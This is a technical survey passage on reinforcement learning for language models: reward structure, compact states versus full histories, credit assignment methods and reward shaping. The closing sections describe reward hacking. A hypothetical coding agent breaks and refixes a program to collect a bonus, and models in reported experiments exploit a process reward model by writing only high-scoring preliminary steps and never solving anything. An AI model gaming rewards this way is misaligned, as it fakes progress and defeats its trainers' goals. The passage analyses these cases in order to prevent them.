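If the state is only the question number, the all-success reward isn't Markov, because the last answer should be rewarded only if all the earlier ones were right. Adding one bit that records whether any earlier answer was wrong makes it Markov. The reward is 1 for a right answer to the last question if the bit shows no earlier failure, and 0 otherwise. For 30 questions this takes 59 states, whereas treating every sequence of earlier answers as a separate state takes more than a billion. A reward machine with two memory states can store the bit for a test of any length.

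However, this representation doesn't help the student, because updating the bit requires knowing whether each answer was right, which is what the student is trying to find out. The table shows how many tests it takes to learn all 30 answers. The large numbers are averages.

| What the student sees | Answers chosen at random | Answers chosen by the student |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each answer was right | 1 | 1 |
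| The number of right answers | About 30 | 30 |
| After each answer, whether there has been a mistake so far | 537 million | At most 30 |
| Whether the whole test was perfect | 1.07 billion | 537 million |

A student who sees the bit and chooses the answers learns something new from every failed test, because the bit changes at the first mistake. If the answers are random, seeing the bit helps much less, because learning the last answer requires a test with the first 29 right, which happens on average once in 537 million tests.

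Coverage over the enlarged state explains this. When the best policy reaches question 30, the bit is always set to "no failure". The random policy reaches question 30 without a failure only once in 2²⁹ tests, and then gives the right answer half the time. The coverage ratio is therefore 2 at the first question, 1,024 at the tenth and 2³⁰ at the last. The ratio of 2 in Ren and Xie's theorem is calculated over every visit to question 30, including those after a mistake, when neither answer can earn anything.

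If the data included the bit, the score would be a sum of Markov step rewards in which only the last could be nonzero, and Ren and Xie's bound for sums would apply with C equal to 2³⁰. The polynomial and exponential bounds are consistent because they depend on coverage of different states.

### Two measures of lost information

Ren and Xie give conditions under which learning from other kinds of score takes only polynomially many trajectories. They define two coefficients, both calculated for the policy that collects the data. The first, κ, measures how well final scores distinguish between step-reward functions:

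κ = the largest value, over pairs of reward functions, of (total average squared difference in step rewards) / (average squared difference in final scores)

In the all-success task, two codes that differ in all H places give different rewards at every step, but different final scores on only 2 of the 2ᴴ possible trajectories. This makes κ at least H × 2ᴴ⁻¹, or about 16 billion for 30 steps.

The second coefficient, χ, replaces the final scores in the denominator with the targets the learner uses to update its value estimates. For a sum, χ is 1. In the all-success task, the target multiplies each step's reward by the chance of completing the remaining steps, so a difference early in the episode almost disappears if later success is unlikely. If each remaining step succeeds with probability p, χ can grow as fast as p⁻²ᴴ. For 30 steps, that is about 10¹⁸ if p is 0.5, about 560 if p is 0.9, and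 less than 2 if p is 0.99.

A generalized version of OPAC then has an error of order

V²L × ( √(κH²C/n) + √(χH⁴/n) )

where V is the highest possible score and L limits how sharply the score can respond to one step's reward. The learner must know the rule that combines the steps, and must be able to apply it backwards from the end. At each step, the rule may multiply the later score by a number between 0 and 1 and add another number, with both depending only on that step's reward.

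κ measures how hard it is to recover the step rewards, so a task that doesn't require recovering them can be easy even when κ is large. Ren and Xie consider a score equal to the highest reward in the episode and suppose the last step always gives the maximum possible reward. Every trajectory in the data then has the same score, so κ is infinite and nobody can recover the earlier rewards. But every policy that stays within the data is already optimal.

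### Which assumptions language models meet

When the state is the full text, the final score is a sum whose only nonzero term is the last, so the theorems about sums apply to all-or-nothing scores. But coverage is much worse, because the ratio for the last state and action equals the ratio for the whole trajectory. The result of Jia and colleagues is useful because state-action coverage has an advantage over trajectory coverage, and that advantage disappears here.

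This may overstate the difficulty for a neural network. Ren and Xie note that one can replace the coverage ratio with a weaker measure that considers only the functions the learner might use. If a network treats similar texts alike, it may not need data on each one.

Transitions are deterministic when a model only writes text, so the reward for a step equals the optimal value of the action minus the optimal value of the next state. Chen and colleagues use this to derive step rewards from a candidate value function. Their algorithm for this setting is simpler and doesn't need completeness, the assumption that the learner's functions can also represent every one-step update of its value estimates. OPAC needs a version of this assumption, which is hard to check for a neural network. Agents that use tools often get random responses, so the simpler algorithm's guarantee doesn't cover them.

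Ren and Xie connect the all-success task to mathematical reasoning, where a verifier may require every step to be correct. Jia and colleagues point out that a model can make a mistake along the way and still reach the right answer, so a grader that checks only the final answer is more lenient. Most mathematical problems also have many correct solutions, whereas the hidden code has only one.

Pretraining also makes such tasks easier by raising the chance that each step succeeds. If each of 30 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.5, the whole episode succeeds about once in a billion attempts. At 0.9 it succeeds about once in 24 attempts, and at 0.99 about three times in four. Longer episodes can cancel this advantage: with 1,000 steps at 0.99 each, about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds.

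When no response in a GRPO group succeeds, they all score 0, so subtracting the mean gives each one an advantage of 0 and the group provides no learning signal. Unlike OPAC and the algorithms of Chen and colleagues, GRPO doesn't estimate step rewards or values, so the guarantees for those algorithms don't apply to it.

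## Experiments comparing full histories with compact states

The bounds from learning theory don't determine how well a neural network generalizes from one history to another. Yuan and Xie tested this by training networks on different kinds of input.

Their smallest test is a combination lock with 10 positions. They trained two small networks with deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The network that received its current position learned the code within 30,000 steps, while the one that received the list of its moves so far still couldn't open the lock after 800,000.

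A likely explanation for this failure is that a learner can work out its current position from a list of moves only if it already knows the code. The number of possible sequences doesn't explain the failure, because there are only 1,024 sequences of 10 moves. If episodes had no time limit, an agent moving at random would open the lock about once every 2,046 moves, or hundreds of times in 800,000 moves. Neither network received the full history of positions and moves.

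### Three puzzles and three kinds of input

The main experiments use two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and three puzzles. Sudoku is the familiar number puzzle, Futoshiki is a similar one with "greater than" signs between cells, and Sokoban involves pushing boxes onto targets. Yuan and Xie first gave each model a short supervised warm-up on the puzzle. They then trained it with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 otherwise. The model makes one move per turn, and its input takes one of three forms:

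- **Action-only:** the starting board and the list of moves since then.
- **Full history:** every board and every move so far, including the current board.
- **Compact state:** the current board alone.

Yuan and Xie treat the action-only version as the standard way to train language models. The puzzles have fixed rules, so this version's input determines the current board, but the model has to compute the board itself. The full-history version is the fairer test of using the history as the state.

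The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded after training, with 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. The second number in each cell is for puzzles harder than those used in training.

| Model and puzzle | Action-only | Full history | Compact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 / 69.2 | 91.1 / 71.2 | 97.1 / 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 / 0.0 | 57.4 / 30.2 | 76.1 / 31.6 |
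| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 / 0.0 | 44.4 / 16.9 | 75.0 / 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 / 0.0 | 83.0 / 57.1 | 86.0 / 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 20.4 | 89.7 / 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 / 24.9 | 67.4 / 25.2 | 79.8 / 28.3 |

On puzzles of the training difficulty, adding the boards to the action history raises the success rate by an average of 38 percentage points. Removing everything except the current board raises it by about another 19 points. Most of the gap between the first and last columns therefore comes from whether the model sees the current board, and a smaller part from the extra history.

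That smaller part still varies from 3 points to 46. The 3-point difference means little, because each test has only 100 puzzles and the results don't show how much scores vary between repeated training runs. The differences of 19 to 46 points on Sokoban, and of 31 points for Qwen3-4B on Futoshiki, are harder to explain as noise.

In the two versions that receive the current board, the real puzzle program supplies each new board during training, and a separate model predicts it during testing. Yuan and Xie trained that model on 91,000 to 174,000 examples per puzzle. The action-only version has to update the board without this help, so its low scores partly reflect the difficulty of doing so.

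### Where the gap comes from

After the warm-up, the full-history models solved more puzzles than the compact-state models in five of the six cases. On Sokoban, for example, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 1.4% of attempts with the full history and 0.4% with the compact state. After reinforcement learning, the compact-state models solved more in all six cases. Coverage improves with the starting success rate, so initial coverage can't explain why the full-history model finished behind on Sokoban.

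Training on full histories also taught the model to solve puzzles it couldn't solve before. The full-history version of Qwen3-4B solved 20% of the Futoshiki puzzles at least once in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning and 55% afterwards. The compact-state version went from 11% to 85%, and the action-only version from 5% to 7%.

Yuan and Xie ran another set of experiments with exact advantages to separate generalization from credit assignment. GRPO normally scores a move by whether the whole episode succeeded. In these runs, training instead used an advantage that a program computed for each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In Sudoku and Futoshiki, the advantage is 0 if the puzzle can still be solved after the move and −1 if it can't. In Sokoban, it depends on how the move affects the length of the shortest solution.

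With this feedback, the learner can get a useful signal without completing a puzzle, and it doesn't have to work out which move caused a failure. The remaining differences should mostly reflect how well each model applies what it has learned to new inputs.

| Model and puzzle, with exact advantages | Action-only | Full history | Compact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 90.8 | 94.0 | 97.8 |
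| Qwen3-4B, easier Sokoban | 18.2 | 19.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 54.8 | 51.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 28.9 | 84.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easier Sokoban | 0.2 | 0.2 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 44.1 | 51.9 | 54.2 |

The clearest change was on Futoshiki, where the action-only Qwen3-4B model went from 0.1% to 54.8%. Its input had not changed, so the main obstacle had been the feedback. On the same puzzle, the compact state's advantage over the full history fell from 31 points to 13 for Qwen3-4B, and from 12 to 2 for Qwen2.5-3B. This suggests that much of the disadvantage of full histories comes from learning from a single final score.

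But the two tables differ in more than feedback. In the second set of runs, Yuan and Xie left out the supervised warm-up and used Sokoban puzzles that take 2 to 4 moves instead of 6 to 10. The missing warm-up clearly matters, since Qwen3-4B with the compact state solved only 33.0% of the easier puzzles without it, compared with 76.1% of the harder ones after it. Comparisons within the second table are more reliable. The compact state still helps in most of them, and by 94 points for Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, so generalization accounts for some of the gap too.

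### When the full history does as well or better

More supervised training can remove the disadvantage of the full history. In one experiment, Yuan and Xie saved Qwen2.5-3B at several stages of supervised training on Sudoku and started reinforcement learning from each, with compact-state, full-history and action-only versions. None of the three learned when they started 21% of the way through supervised training. From 43%, the compact-state version learned quickly, the full-history version learned more slowly and finished slightly lower, and the action-only version got no reward. From later starting points, the full-history version caught up with the compact-state one.

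With supervised training alone, full histories sometimes gave the best results. Qwen2.5-3B solved 62.0% of Sudoku attempts with the full history and 51.3% with the compact state. On Futoshiki, the figures were 50.3% and 36.6%. The full history also led on the harder versions of both puzzles but trailed by 17 points on Sokoban. Yuan and Xie explain that a model learning from fixed solutions doesn't have to find them by exploring, so it benefits less from a smaller set of states.

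Yuan and Xie also tested which parts of the full history the trained Qwen3-4B models used. Without the current board, success fell to zero on Sudoku and Futoshiki and to 1.7% on Sokoban. With only the current board, it fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku, from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki and from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. They conclude that the models rely mainly on the current board, but the Sokoban result doesn't fit that conclusion well. Both changes also produce prompts unlike those in training, which could lower scores whatever information the prompts contain.

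### Models that couldn't write notes

Yuan and Xie required the models to output only their next move, with no chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer). When they allowed reasoning, the model often predicted future boards in its text and tried to solve the whole puzzle at once. Forbidding reasoning made the comparison cleaner, but also less like how reasoning models are ordinarily trained. A reasoning model that needs a compact state can write one down, and that text becomes part of its history.

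The puzzles also have an unusually convenient state, a small grid that a program can update without error. Yuan and Xie suggest similar compact states for other tasks, such as the current code and its error logs for debugging, or the results proved so far for mathematics, but they didn't test these. Both models are also small by current standards. The experiments are good evidence that a correct compact state helps when one is available, but weaker evidence about tasks where someone must first work out what the state is.

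### Whether reward teaches a network to track the state

A network that reads the whole history could learn to compute the compact state internally. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether reward is enough to teach it this. The agent steers a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states and fixed rules for moving between them. At each step, the agent or the environment, with equal probability, chooses a symbol that moves the machine to its next state. The agent sees all the symbols but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

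In the parity task, for example, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent succeeds if the final number of 1s is even. It has to track whether the count is odd or even and use the steps it controls to correct an odd count.

Allchin could calculate the best possible success rate because the automaton is known. He also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the automaton's state from the network's internal activity. The main network was a GRU, which updates a fixed-size memory after each symbol. When Allchin trained it with the correct states as labels, it tracked them perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. If the same network fails to track the state under reinforcement learning, lack of capacity can't be the reason.

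It often failed. On parity, a basic training method called A2C reached 66% of the best possible success rate, no better than random play (67%), and the probe performed at chance. PPO, a stronger method, reached about 80% and learned part of the state. Giving A2C five times as much training made no difference on parity, but raised its score from 51% to 95% on another task, deciding whether a binary number is divisible by 3.

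Allchin then generated 153 new automata and trained five networks on each with PPO. Of these, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps odd and even and a 0 leaves them unchanged. No symbol resets a permutation automaton, so a network that loses track of the state can't recover by waiting for a reset. The networks failed the state test on 86 of the 103, meaning that the probe's average score was less than halfway between the score for always guessing the most common state and a perfect score. They also failed on 20 of the other 50.

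The networks rarely succeeded without learning the state, reaching 85% of the best possible reward on only two of the 106 automata that failed the test. But in a task where the string has to end in 1000, the agent reached only 41% of the best possible reward even though the probe could read the state well.

The failures may occur because chance hides the effect of early actions. In parity, a single random symbol later makes odd and even equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent hasn't yet learned to react to later symbols, an early action affects its average reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With 10 steps left, the probability of this is 1 in 1,024. The history still contains the early action, but the final score gives almost no information about whether that action was good.

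An experiment with potential-based shaping supports this explanation. Allchin added a reward at each step for the change in the true state's value. The agent still read the same symbols, but the probe now recovered about as much of the parity state from the agent as from a network trained directly to predict it.

Better observations also helped. In a task based on divisibility by 5, Allchin added an extra symbol that revealed the true state on about one step in ten and was usually noise otherwise. This raised the agent's reward from 50% to 90% of the best possible.

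These failures may be uncommon in practical workflows. The automata Allchin extracted from two checksum or divisibility rules were both hard to learn. Those extracted from seven real process logs, in areas such as purchasing, hospital billing and loan applications, were all learnable, but they simplify those processes, and seven is a small sample.

Allchin also ran a preliminary version with Qwen2.5 language models, again without chain of thought. After fine-tuning to predict the state directly, the models tracked counters only partly over 8 symbols and much less well over 24. Models with 14 billion parameters did no better than those with 1.5 billion on the longer counting tasks, though the parity results were too unstable to compare.

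In this version, a longer history can also help an agent that isn't given the state. In a task based on divisibility by 7, with 8 symbols and the agent controlling 80% of steps, the best policy that remembers only the last symbol earns 71% of the maximum. Remembering two symbols raises this to 76%, and four to 96%. In five of six runs, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-3B's score close to the maximum, but the score then fell below random play in four of those runs and returned to its earlier, lower level in the fifth.

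### Limits of transformers

Most language models are transformers, which look back over the whole context at each step instead of updating a fixed-size memory. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* that this makes some hidden states hard to track. Changing one early symbol in a history of n symbols changes a given transformer's final output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. But in the parity task, where the agent must track whether the number of 1s is odd or even, changing one symbol reverses the right answer. Over a long enough history, the difference in output becomes too small for the agent to use when choosing actions, assuming that the part that chooses them responds smoothly to the output.

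Lu and colleagues also prove that, for some automata, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the state over every history length, even if its layers can grow wider at a polynomial rate. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and relies on a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory. They add that transformers are very good at tasks that only require recalling a few past observations and combining them in simple ways. A reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier is closer to this kind of task than to parity.

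Both results concern a transformer that maps the history to an action without writing intermediate steps. If the model instead writes "odd" or "even" after every symbol, it only has to read the last word it wrote and the next symbol. For transformers that don't write these steps, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) points out that hiding an automaton's states doesn't change what a transformer can represent, but can make the task much harder to learn.

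Other architectures can recover the state accurately from a history. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), a predictor network reads the history and a second network chooses the actions. A probe recovered the automaton's state from the predictor with over 99% accuracy in two tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Its accuracy was 94% in a grid task where the agent must match a run of *a*s with an equal run of *b*s, which no finite machine can check for runs of unlimited length. The average reward on the grid task was 7.37 when the predictor was Mamba, which updates a memory at each step, but only 0.17 with a transformer and 0.20 with an older recurrent network. Their rewards were much closer on the one robot task where all three were compared, so the choice of architecture seems to matter most when the agent has to count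 without a fixed limit.

### Learning what to keep

An agent can also learn its own compact state. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains two networks to increase reward. One updates a small memory from its previous contents, the last action and the new observation, and the other chooses the next action from that memory alone. On five tasks, with ten runs each, this method performed better than two methods that train the memory to predict future observations.

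Most of these tasks give rewards throughout the episode, not only at the end, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that agents often fail to learn the state from reward. In addition, Kar and colleagues measured reward, not whether the memory matched the true state. They didn't compare their method with a policy that reads the full history, so the results don't show whether the smaller memory is an advantage.

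Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, made that comparison with a language model that does write out its reasoning. Their method, Delethink, deletes most of the model's earlier reasoning at regular intervals. The model first writes up to about 8,000 tokens. It then starts a new context containing the question, the first hundred tokens of its reasoning and the last 4,000 or so, which leaves room for about 4,000 new ones. Five contexts allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning. Since the model loses everything else, reinforcement learning rewards it for putting what it needs near the end of each context.

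On competition mathematics, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with Delethink was at least as accurate as the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in its context. When allowed to reason for longer than in training, the Delethink model kept improving while the full-context model levelled off. The Delethink model also did as well or slightly better on science questions and coding.

Delethink's saving in computation is clearer than its gain in accuracy. The computation needed to read a full context grows with the square of its length, whereas Delethink's grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. For reasoning that averages just under 100,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on one H100 graphics processor would take 27 months with the full context and 7 months with Delethink.

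It works partly because existing reasoning models can already continue from a shortened context. Without extra training, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters kept most of their usual performance. Their reasoning apparently repeats or carries forward much of the important information, so the last 4,000 tokens often work as a compact state without being designed as one.

Whether the shortened context is enough also depends on the grader. Aghajohari and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the deleted reasoning. If a grader also penalized a forbidden step near the start, the shortened context might not show whether the model had taken it, and the same problem would arise as in the two-state task.

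## Experiments on credit assignment under outcome graders

Yuan and Xie could give their models an exact advantage for each move because a program can solve small puzzles completely. For a long mathematical argument or a software repair, the trainer has to estimate how much each step contributed to the final score.

### One failed episode

Suppose a model attempts a problem in four steps, and a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the start, the model has a 0.5 chance of success. The first step only restates the problem, so the chance stays at 0.5. In the second, the model finds a good method, which raises the chance to 0.9. In the third, it makes an algebra mistake, which lowers the chance to 0.1. The model doesn't notice the mistake, and the final score is 0.

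The true credit for a step is the change in the chance of success, assuming that the current model writes the rest.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | True credit | Group-relative credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2. Finds a good method | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3. Makes a mistake | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4. Gives the wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

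The true credits add up to −0.5, which is the final score minus the starting chance of success. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives this identity for single tokens. The terms cancel as they do in the stepwise reward on the history tree, with the chance of success as the utility of an unfinished history.

The last column assumes that half the responses in the GRPO group succeeded. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn each −0.5 into −1. Both values are negative, so training makes the good method less likely as well as the mistake.

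Over many episodes, these errors average out. After the second step, nine attempts in ten succeed and earn +0.5, and one fails and earns −0.5, so the second step's average credit is +0.4, which is its true credit. The mistake in the third step averages −0.4 instead of −0.8, but every alternative at that step also gets 0.4 more than its true credit, so the differences between the options are still correct.

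Learning from the final score alone is noisy. Each episode gives a step +0.5 or −0.5, so the typical error in the average falls to 0.05 only after about 100 episodes through the same step. When the state is the full history, few episodes share a step, so the network has to generalize from similar steps. Better credit assignment can reduce this noise, but the final score ranks the behaviour correctly without it.

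### Estimating the chance of success

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, published through July 2026. It sorts their methods by what they assign credit to (a token, a segment, a turn or a whole agent) and by how they compute it. Zhang warns against ranking methods across papers, because the papers use different models, tasks and amounts of compute.

The most direct approach is to sample continuations. VinePPO, one of the methods in the survey, stops at an intermediate point, has the model finish the response several times, and averages the scores. A step's credit is the average after it minus the average before it. With ten continuations at each point, the typical error in the credit for the example's second step is about 0.18, which is small enough to detect a step worth 0.4 but not one worth 0.1. Sampling at many points in a long response also takes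 a lot of compute.

An option that takes less compute is to train a value function, a network that predicts the final score from the text so far, as PPO does. Errors in the prediction become errors in the credit. If the network predicts 0.6 instead of 0.9 after the second step, that step's credit drops from 0.4 to 0.1, and the third step's credit changes from −0.8 to −0.5. For agents, Zhang describes AgentPRM, which trains its value function by moving the prediction for each state towards the prediction for the next. It reportedly needs an eighth as many samples as a process reward model trained on sampled continuations.

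Li and colleagues estimate the chance of success without training a value function or sampling extra continuations. Their method, OPPO, works through a finished response one token at a time:

1. Start from the success rate of the group, adjusted slightly so that it is never exactly 0 or 1.
2. Compute the probability the model gives to the next token in the response, first normally and then with the correct answer added to the prompt.
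3. Divide the second probability by the first. A ratio above 1 means that knowing the answer makes the token more likely, so the token counts as evidence of success.
4. Multiply the odds of success by this ratio and convert the result back to a probability.
5. Credit the token with the change in that probability.

In the example, a chance of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, and 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the ratios in the second step must multiply to 9, and those in the third to 1/81. When the outcome is nearly certain, a small change in the odds hardly affects the probability, so the same evidence has less effect.

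These ratios are approximate because Bayes' theorem requires the token's probability in failed responses. OPPO uses the token's ordinary probability instead, which is close only when failure is likely. OPPO also makes every token's credit negative if the response did worse than the group average and positive if it did better, regardless of the sign of the token's own estimate. In the example, the good second step would get −0.4 before a final normalization, a larger penalty than the fourth step would get for its wrong answer.

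OPPO needed this correction to outperform GRPO. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition problems with GRPO, with OPPO, and with versions of OPPO that each left out one component. Without the sign correction, the model scored 43.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 46.4% for GRPO and 49.5% for full OPPO. Its training reward rose quickly at first but fell after about 150 updates, as the ratios became extreme for tokens with only a superficial connection to the answer.

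The gain on the AIME amounts to about one problem, since the test has only 30. Full OPPO also raised the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 72.8% to 76.0%, and the score on a coding benchmark from 31.5% to 34.2%. The gain on MATH-500 was larger for long responses. For those over 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 62.8% with OPPO and 52.0% with GRPO, while for the shortest responses the two were within a point of each other. This is consistent with OPPO reducing the noise from giving every token the same credit.

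In these comparisons, GRPO and OPPO used the same training problems and answer checker, and the model read the full text so far in both. The final score already expressed the task, so OPPO's gains came from improving how well the model learned it rather than from a more expressive reward. Some of the improvement may come from OPPO showing the model the correct answer during scoring, since GRPO uses the answer only to check the result.

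### Credit for reaching known milestones

All these methods depend on some responses succeeding. If every response in a group fails, the trainer can still reward partial progress if it has another source of information. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* uses one reference solution per problem. The method lists the solution's intermediate results and counts how many the response has reached. The reward for each segment of the response is the increase in that count. A response that reaches the final answer gets credit for every intermediate result, so the model is not penalized for finding a shorter route.

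The paper tested this on synthetic word problems that take a chain of 8, 16 or 24 steps to solve. The model was Qwen3-1.7B, and a Gemini model judged which points each response had reached. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training on 400 million tokens.

| Reward in training | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
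| Right final answer | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Points reached, one total for the response | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points reached, credited by segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

The last two rows separate the benefit of partial credit from the benefit of placing it correctly. At 16 steps, partial credit raises the success rate by 25 percentage points, and assigning it by segment adds another 8. At 24 steps, partial credit helps only when it is assigned by segment. On the easiest problems, segment credit does slightly worse than crediting only the final answer.

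A theorem in the paper explains why the final answer is a weak signal on long problems. If the model reaches each point with probability p once it has reached the earlier ones, the updates' signal-to-noise ratio falls in proportion to p^(n/2), where n is the number of points. When p is 0.5, the ratio halves with every two extra points. With segment credit, it falls no faster than 1/log n under the paper's assumptions.

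Gains on real competition problems were smaller and less consistent. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the success rate from 35.4% to 37.9% on one 2025 competition but lowered it from 56.0% to 53.5% on another.

### Several rewards and many turns

Some tasks have more than one grader. When a model turns a question into a database query, for example, separate graders may check the format of the response, whether the query runs, and whether it returns the right result. If the query is right but the response lacks a required tag, GRPO applies the penalty for the missing tag to the query as well.

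Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, try to direct each reward to the part of the response it concerns. Their method, MRTPO, reruns the model over its finished response with information from all the checks in the prompt, such as a database error message and the correct query. It then leaves out the information from one check at a time. If removing the error message changes the model's predictions mainly at a misspelled table name, that token gets more of the credit or blame from the check on whether the query runs. The weight of a token is

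(1 − β) + β × (relevance of this token) / (average relevance)

With β at 0.5, for example, a token with five times the average relevance has a weight of 3, and an irrelevant token has 0.5. The weights average 1, so each reward's total credit for the response stays the same.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model averaged 70.9% accuracy on six sets of database questions when trained with GRPO, 71.6% with a method that normalizes each reward separately, and 73.2% with MRTPO. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 65.4%, 67.3% and 68.6% with the same three methods. The evidence that MRTPO outperforms separate normalization is weaker for the smaller model, because MRTPO's lead was 1.3 points, while the standard deviation of the separate-normalization score across training runs was 1.7 points.

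For agents, the turn is often the natural unit of credit. Turn-PPO, as Zhang describes it, calculates one advantage for each complete response to the environment. SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and credits each turn with the increase in that estimate. GiGPO finds situations that recur across episodes and compares the outcomes of the choices made in them. It depends on compact states, because full histories rarely match.

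Sampling continuations is harder for agents because the trainer must also restore files, web pages and other parts of the environment. Without sampled continuations, a transcript may not even show whether an action helped. Zhang proves this abstractly, and a simple example can illustrate it. Records show a person choosing servers A and B equally often and always succeeding, but they omit a status light that the person could see. Perhaps A always works and B works only when the light indicates B, or perhaps B always works and A works only when the light indicates A. The records are the same in both cases, but A is the better choice in the first and B in the second.

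The problem doesn't arise when the choice depends only on the recorded history and the model's own random sampling, as in ordinary training with a complete record. It can arise when training uses other people's logs or when the record omits part of what the model saw.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

A reward for intermediate steps can speed up learning, but it can also make a different policy optimal. Potential-based shaping, the method behind the stepwise reward on the history tree, avoids this by adding only γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). If Φ is 0 once the episode is over, the discounted sum of these terms is −Φ(start), whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who introduced the method, also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is an environment in which the bonus makes the wrong policy optimal.

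Suppose a coding agent has 20 actions to repair a program with one failing test. Submitting a program that passes earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. To encourage progress, the designer adds 0.2 whenever the test changes from failing to passing. The agent can now earn more by breaking the program and fixing it again.

| Behaviour | Outcome only | Bonus for each fix | Potential-based reward |
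|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the program and submit it | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Fix and break it repeatedly, then submit a fixed version | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Fix and break it for all 20 actions | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The bonus makes it optimal to break and fix the program repeatedly, and an agent that does this without ever submitting anything scores higher than one that completes the task. The potential-based version sets Φ to 0.2 while the test passes and to 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Breaking the program then reduces the reward by 0.2, which cancels the gain from fixing it.

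The discount factor in the formula also matters, because without it the agent can gain reward by looping between states. Suppose Φ is 1 in one state and 0 in another, γ is 0.9, and the designer gives a reward of Φ(new state) − Φ(old state), without the γ. Moving to the higher state gives 1, and moving back one step later gives −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so each loop gains 0.1. With the γ included, the first move gives 0.9 and the move back is again worth −0.9 after discounting, so looping gains nothing.

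Changes in the chance of success under a fixed policy satisfy this condition, so exact step credits don't change the goal. The condition doesn't cover OPPO's sign correction or MRTPO's weights, because they alter the updates instead of adding a reward. The evidence that they preserve the goal comes from experiments, in which the models did better on the original accuracy measure.

Progressive point matching departs from the condition by design. Its count of points never decreases, so an agent can't gain by looping, but a failed response keeps the credit for the points it reached. The paper proves that if some policy is certain to reach the goal, the optimal policies match those for the final answer. Without that assumption, they may differ. Suppose a problem has four points. Guessing reaches all four 10% of the time and none otherwise, while careful work always reaches three but runs out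 of tokens before the answer. Careful work averages 3 points and guessing averages 0.4, although only guessing ever solves the problem.

The designer may still want to reward the careful work if the model will later have more tokens. In one experiment on very hard problems, models were trained with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and both were given 16,000 in the final test. The model trained with 4,000 did better. The 8,000-token model had learned to guess early and stop. The 4,000-token model had too few tokens to succeed at all at the start, so all of its reward came from intermediate points.

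In other cases, the designer changes the goal because the outcome is only a means to something else. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three text games to try to improve its mathematical reasoning. They multiplied the advantage from winning or losing by a GPT-4 rating of how abstract the reasoning was, then added 0.2 times a rating from −1 to 1 of how the reasoning developed. If the reasoning is entirely specific to the game, the first term is zero, so a loss can earn +0.2 and a win −0.2. The model solved 76% of MATH-500, 5 percentage points more than one trained on wins and losses alone. This gain is evidence that the new goal was more useful for mathematics, not that the model learned the old one better.

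### How models exploited process rewards

Process reward models score each step of a response for correctness. If training adds up these scores, a language model can increase its total reward by writing extra high-scoring steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Stop Summation* with a reward model trained on human labels for individual steps. The reward model gave high scores to steps in which the language model thought about the problem before solving it, so the language model learned to write only those steps and never solve anything. Other language models produced a single step, or none. Adding up the scores made training collapse almost from the beginning.

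One remedy is to value each step by the lowest score from that point on, instead of the sum. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6. The first step gets 1.6 under the sum but −0.7 under the minimum, because it led to the bad third step. Ten more safe steps at 0.9 would add 9 to the sum without changing the minimum. With this change, models performed as well as those trained on verifiable answers, after about 30% as many updates. The best of the three base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks when 10% of the training also used verifiable answers.

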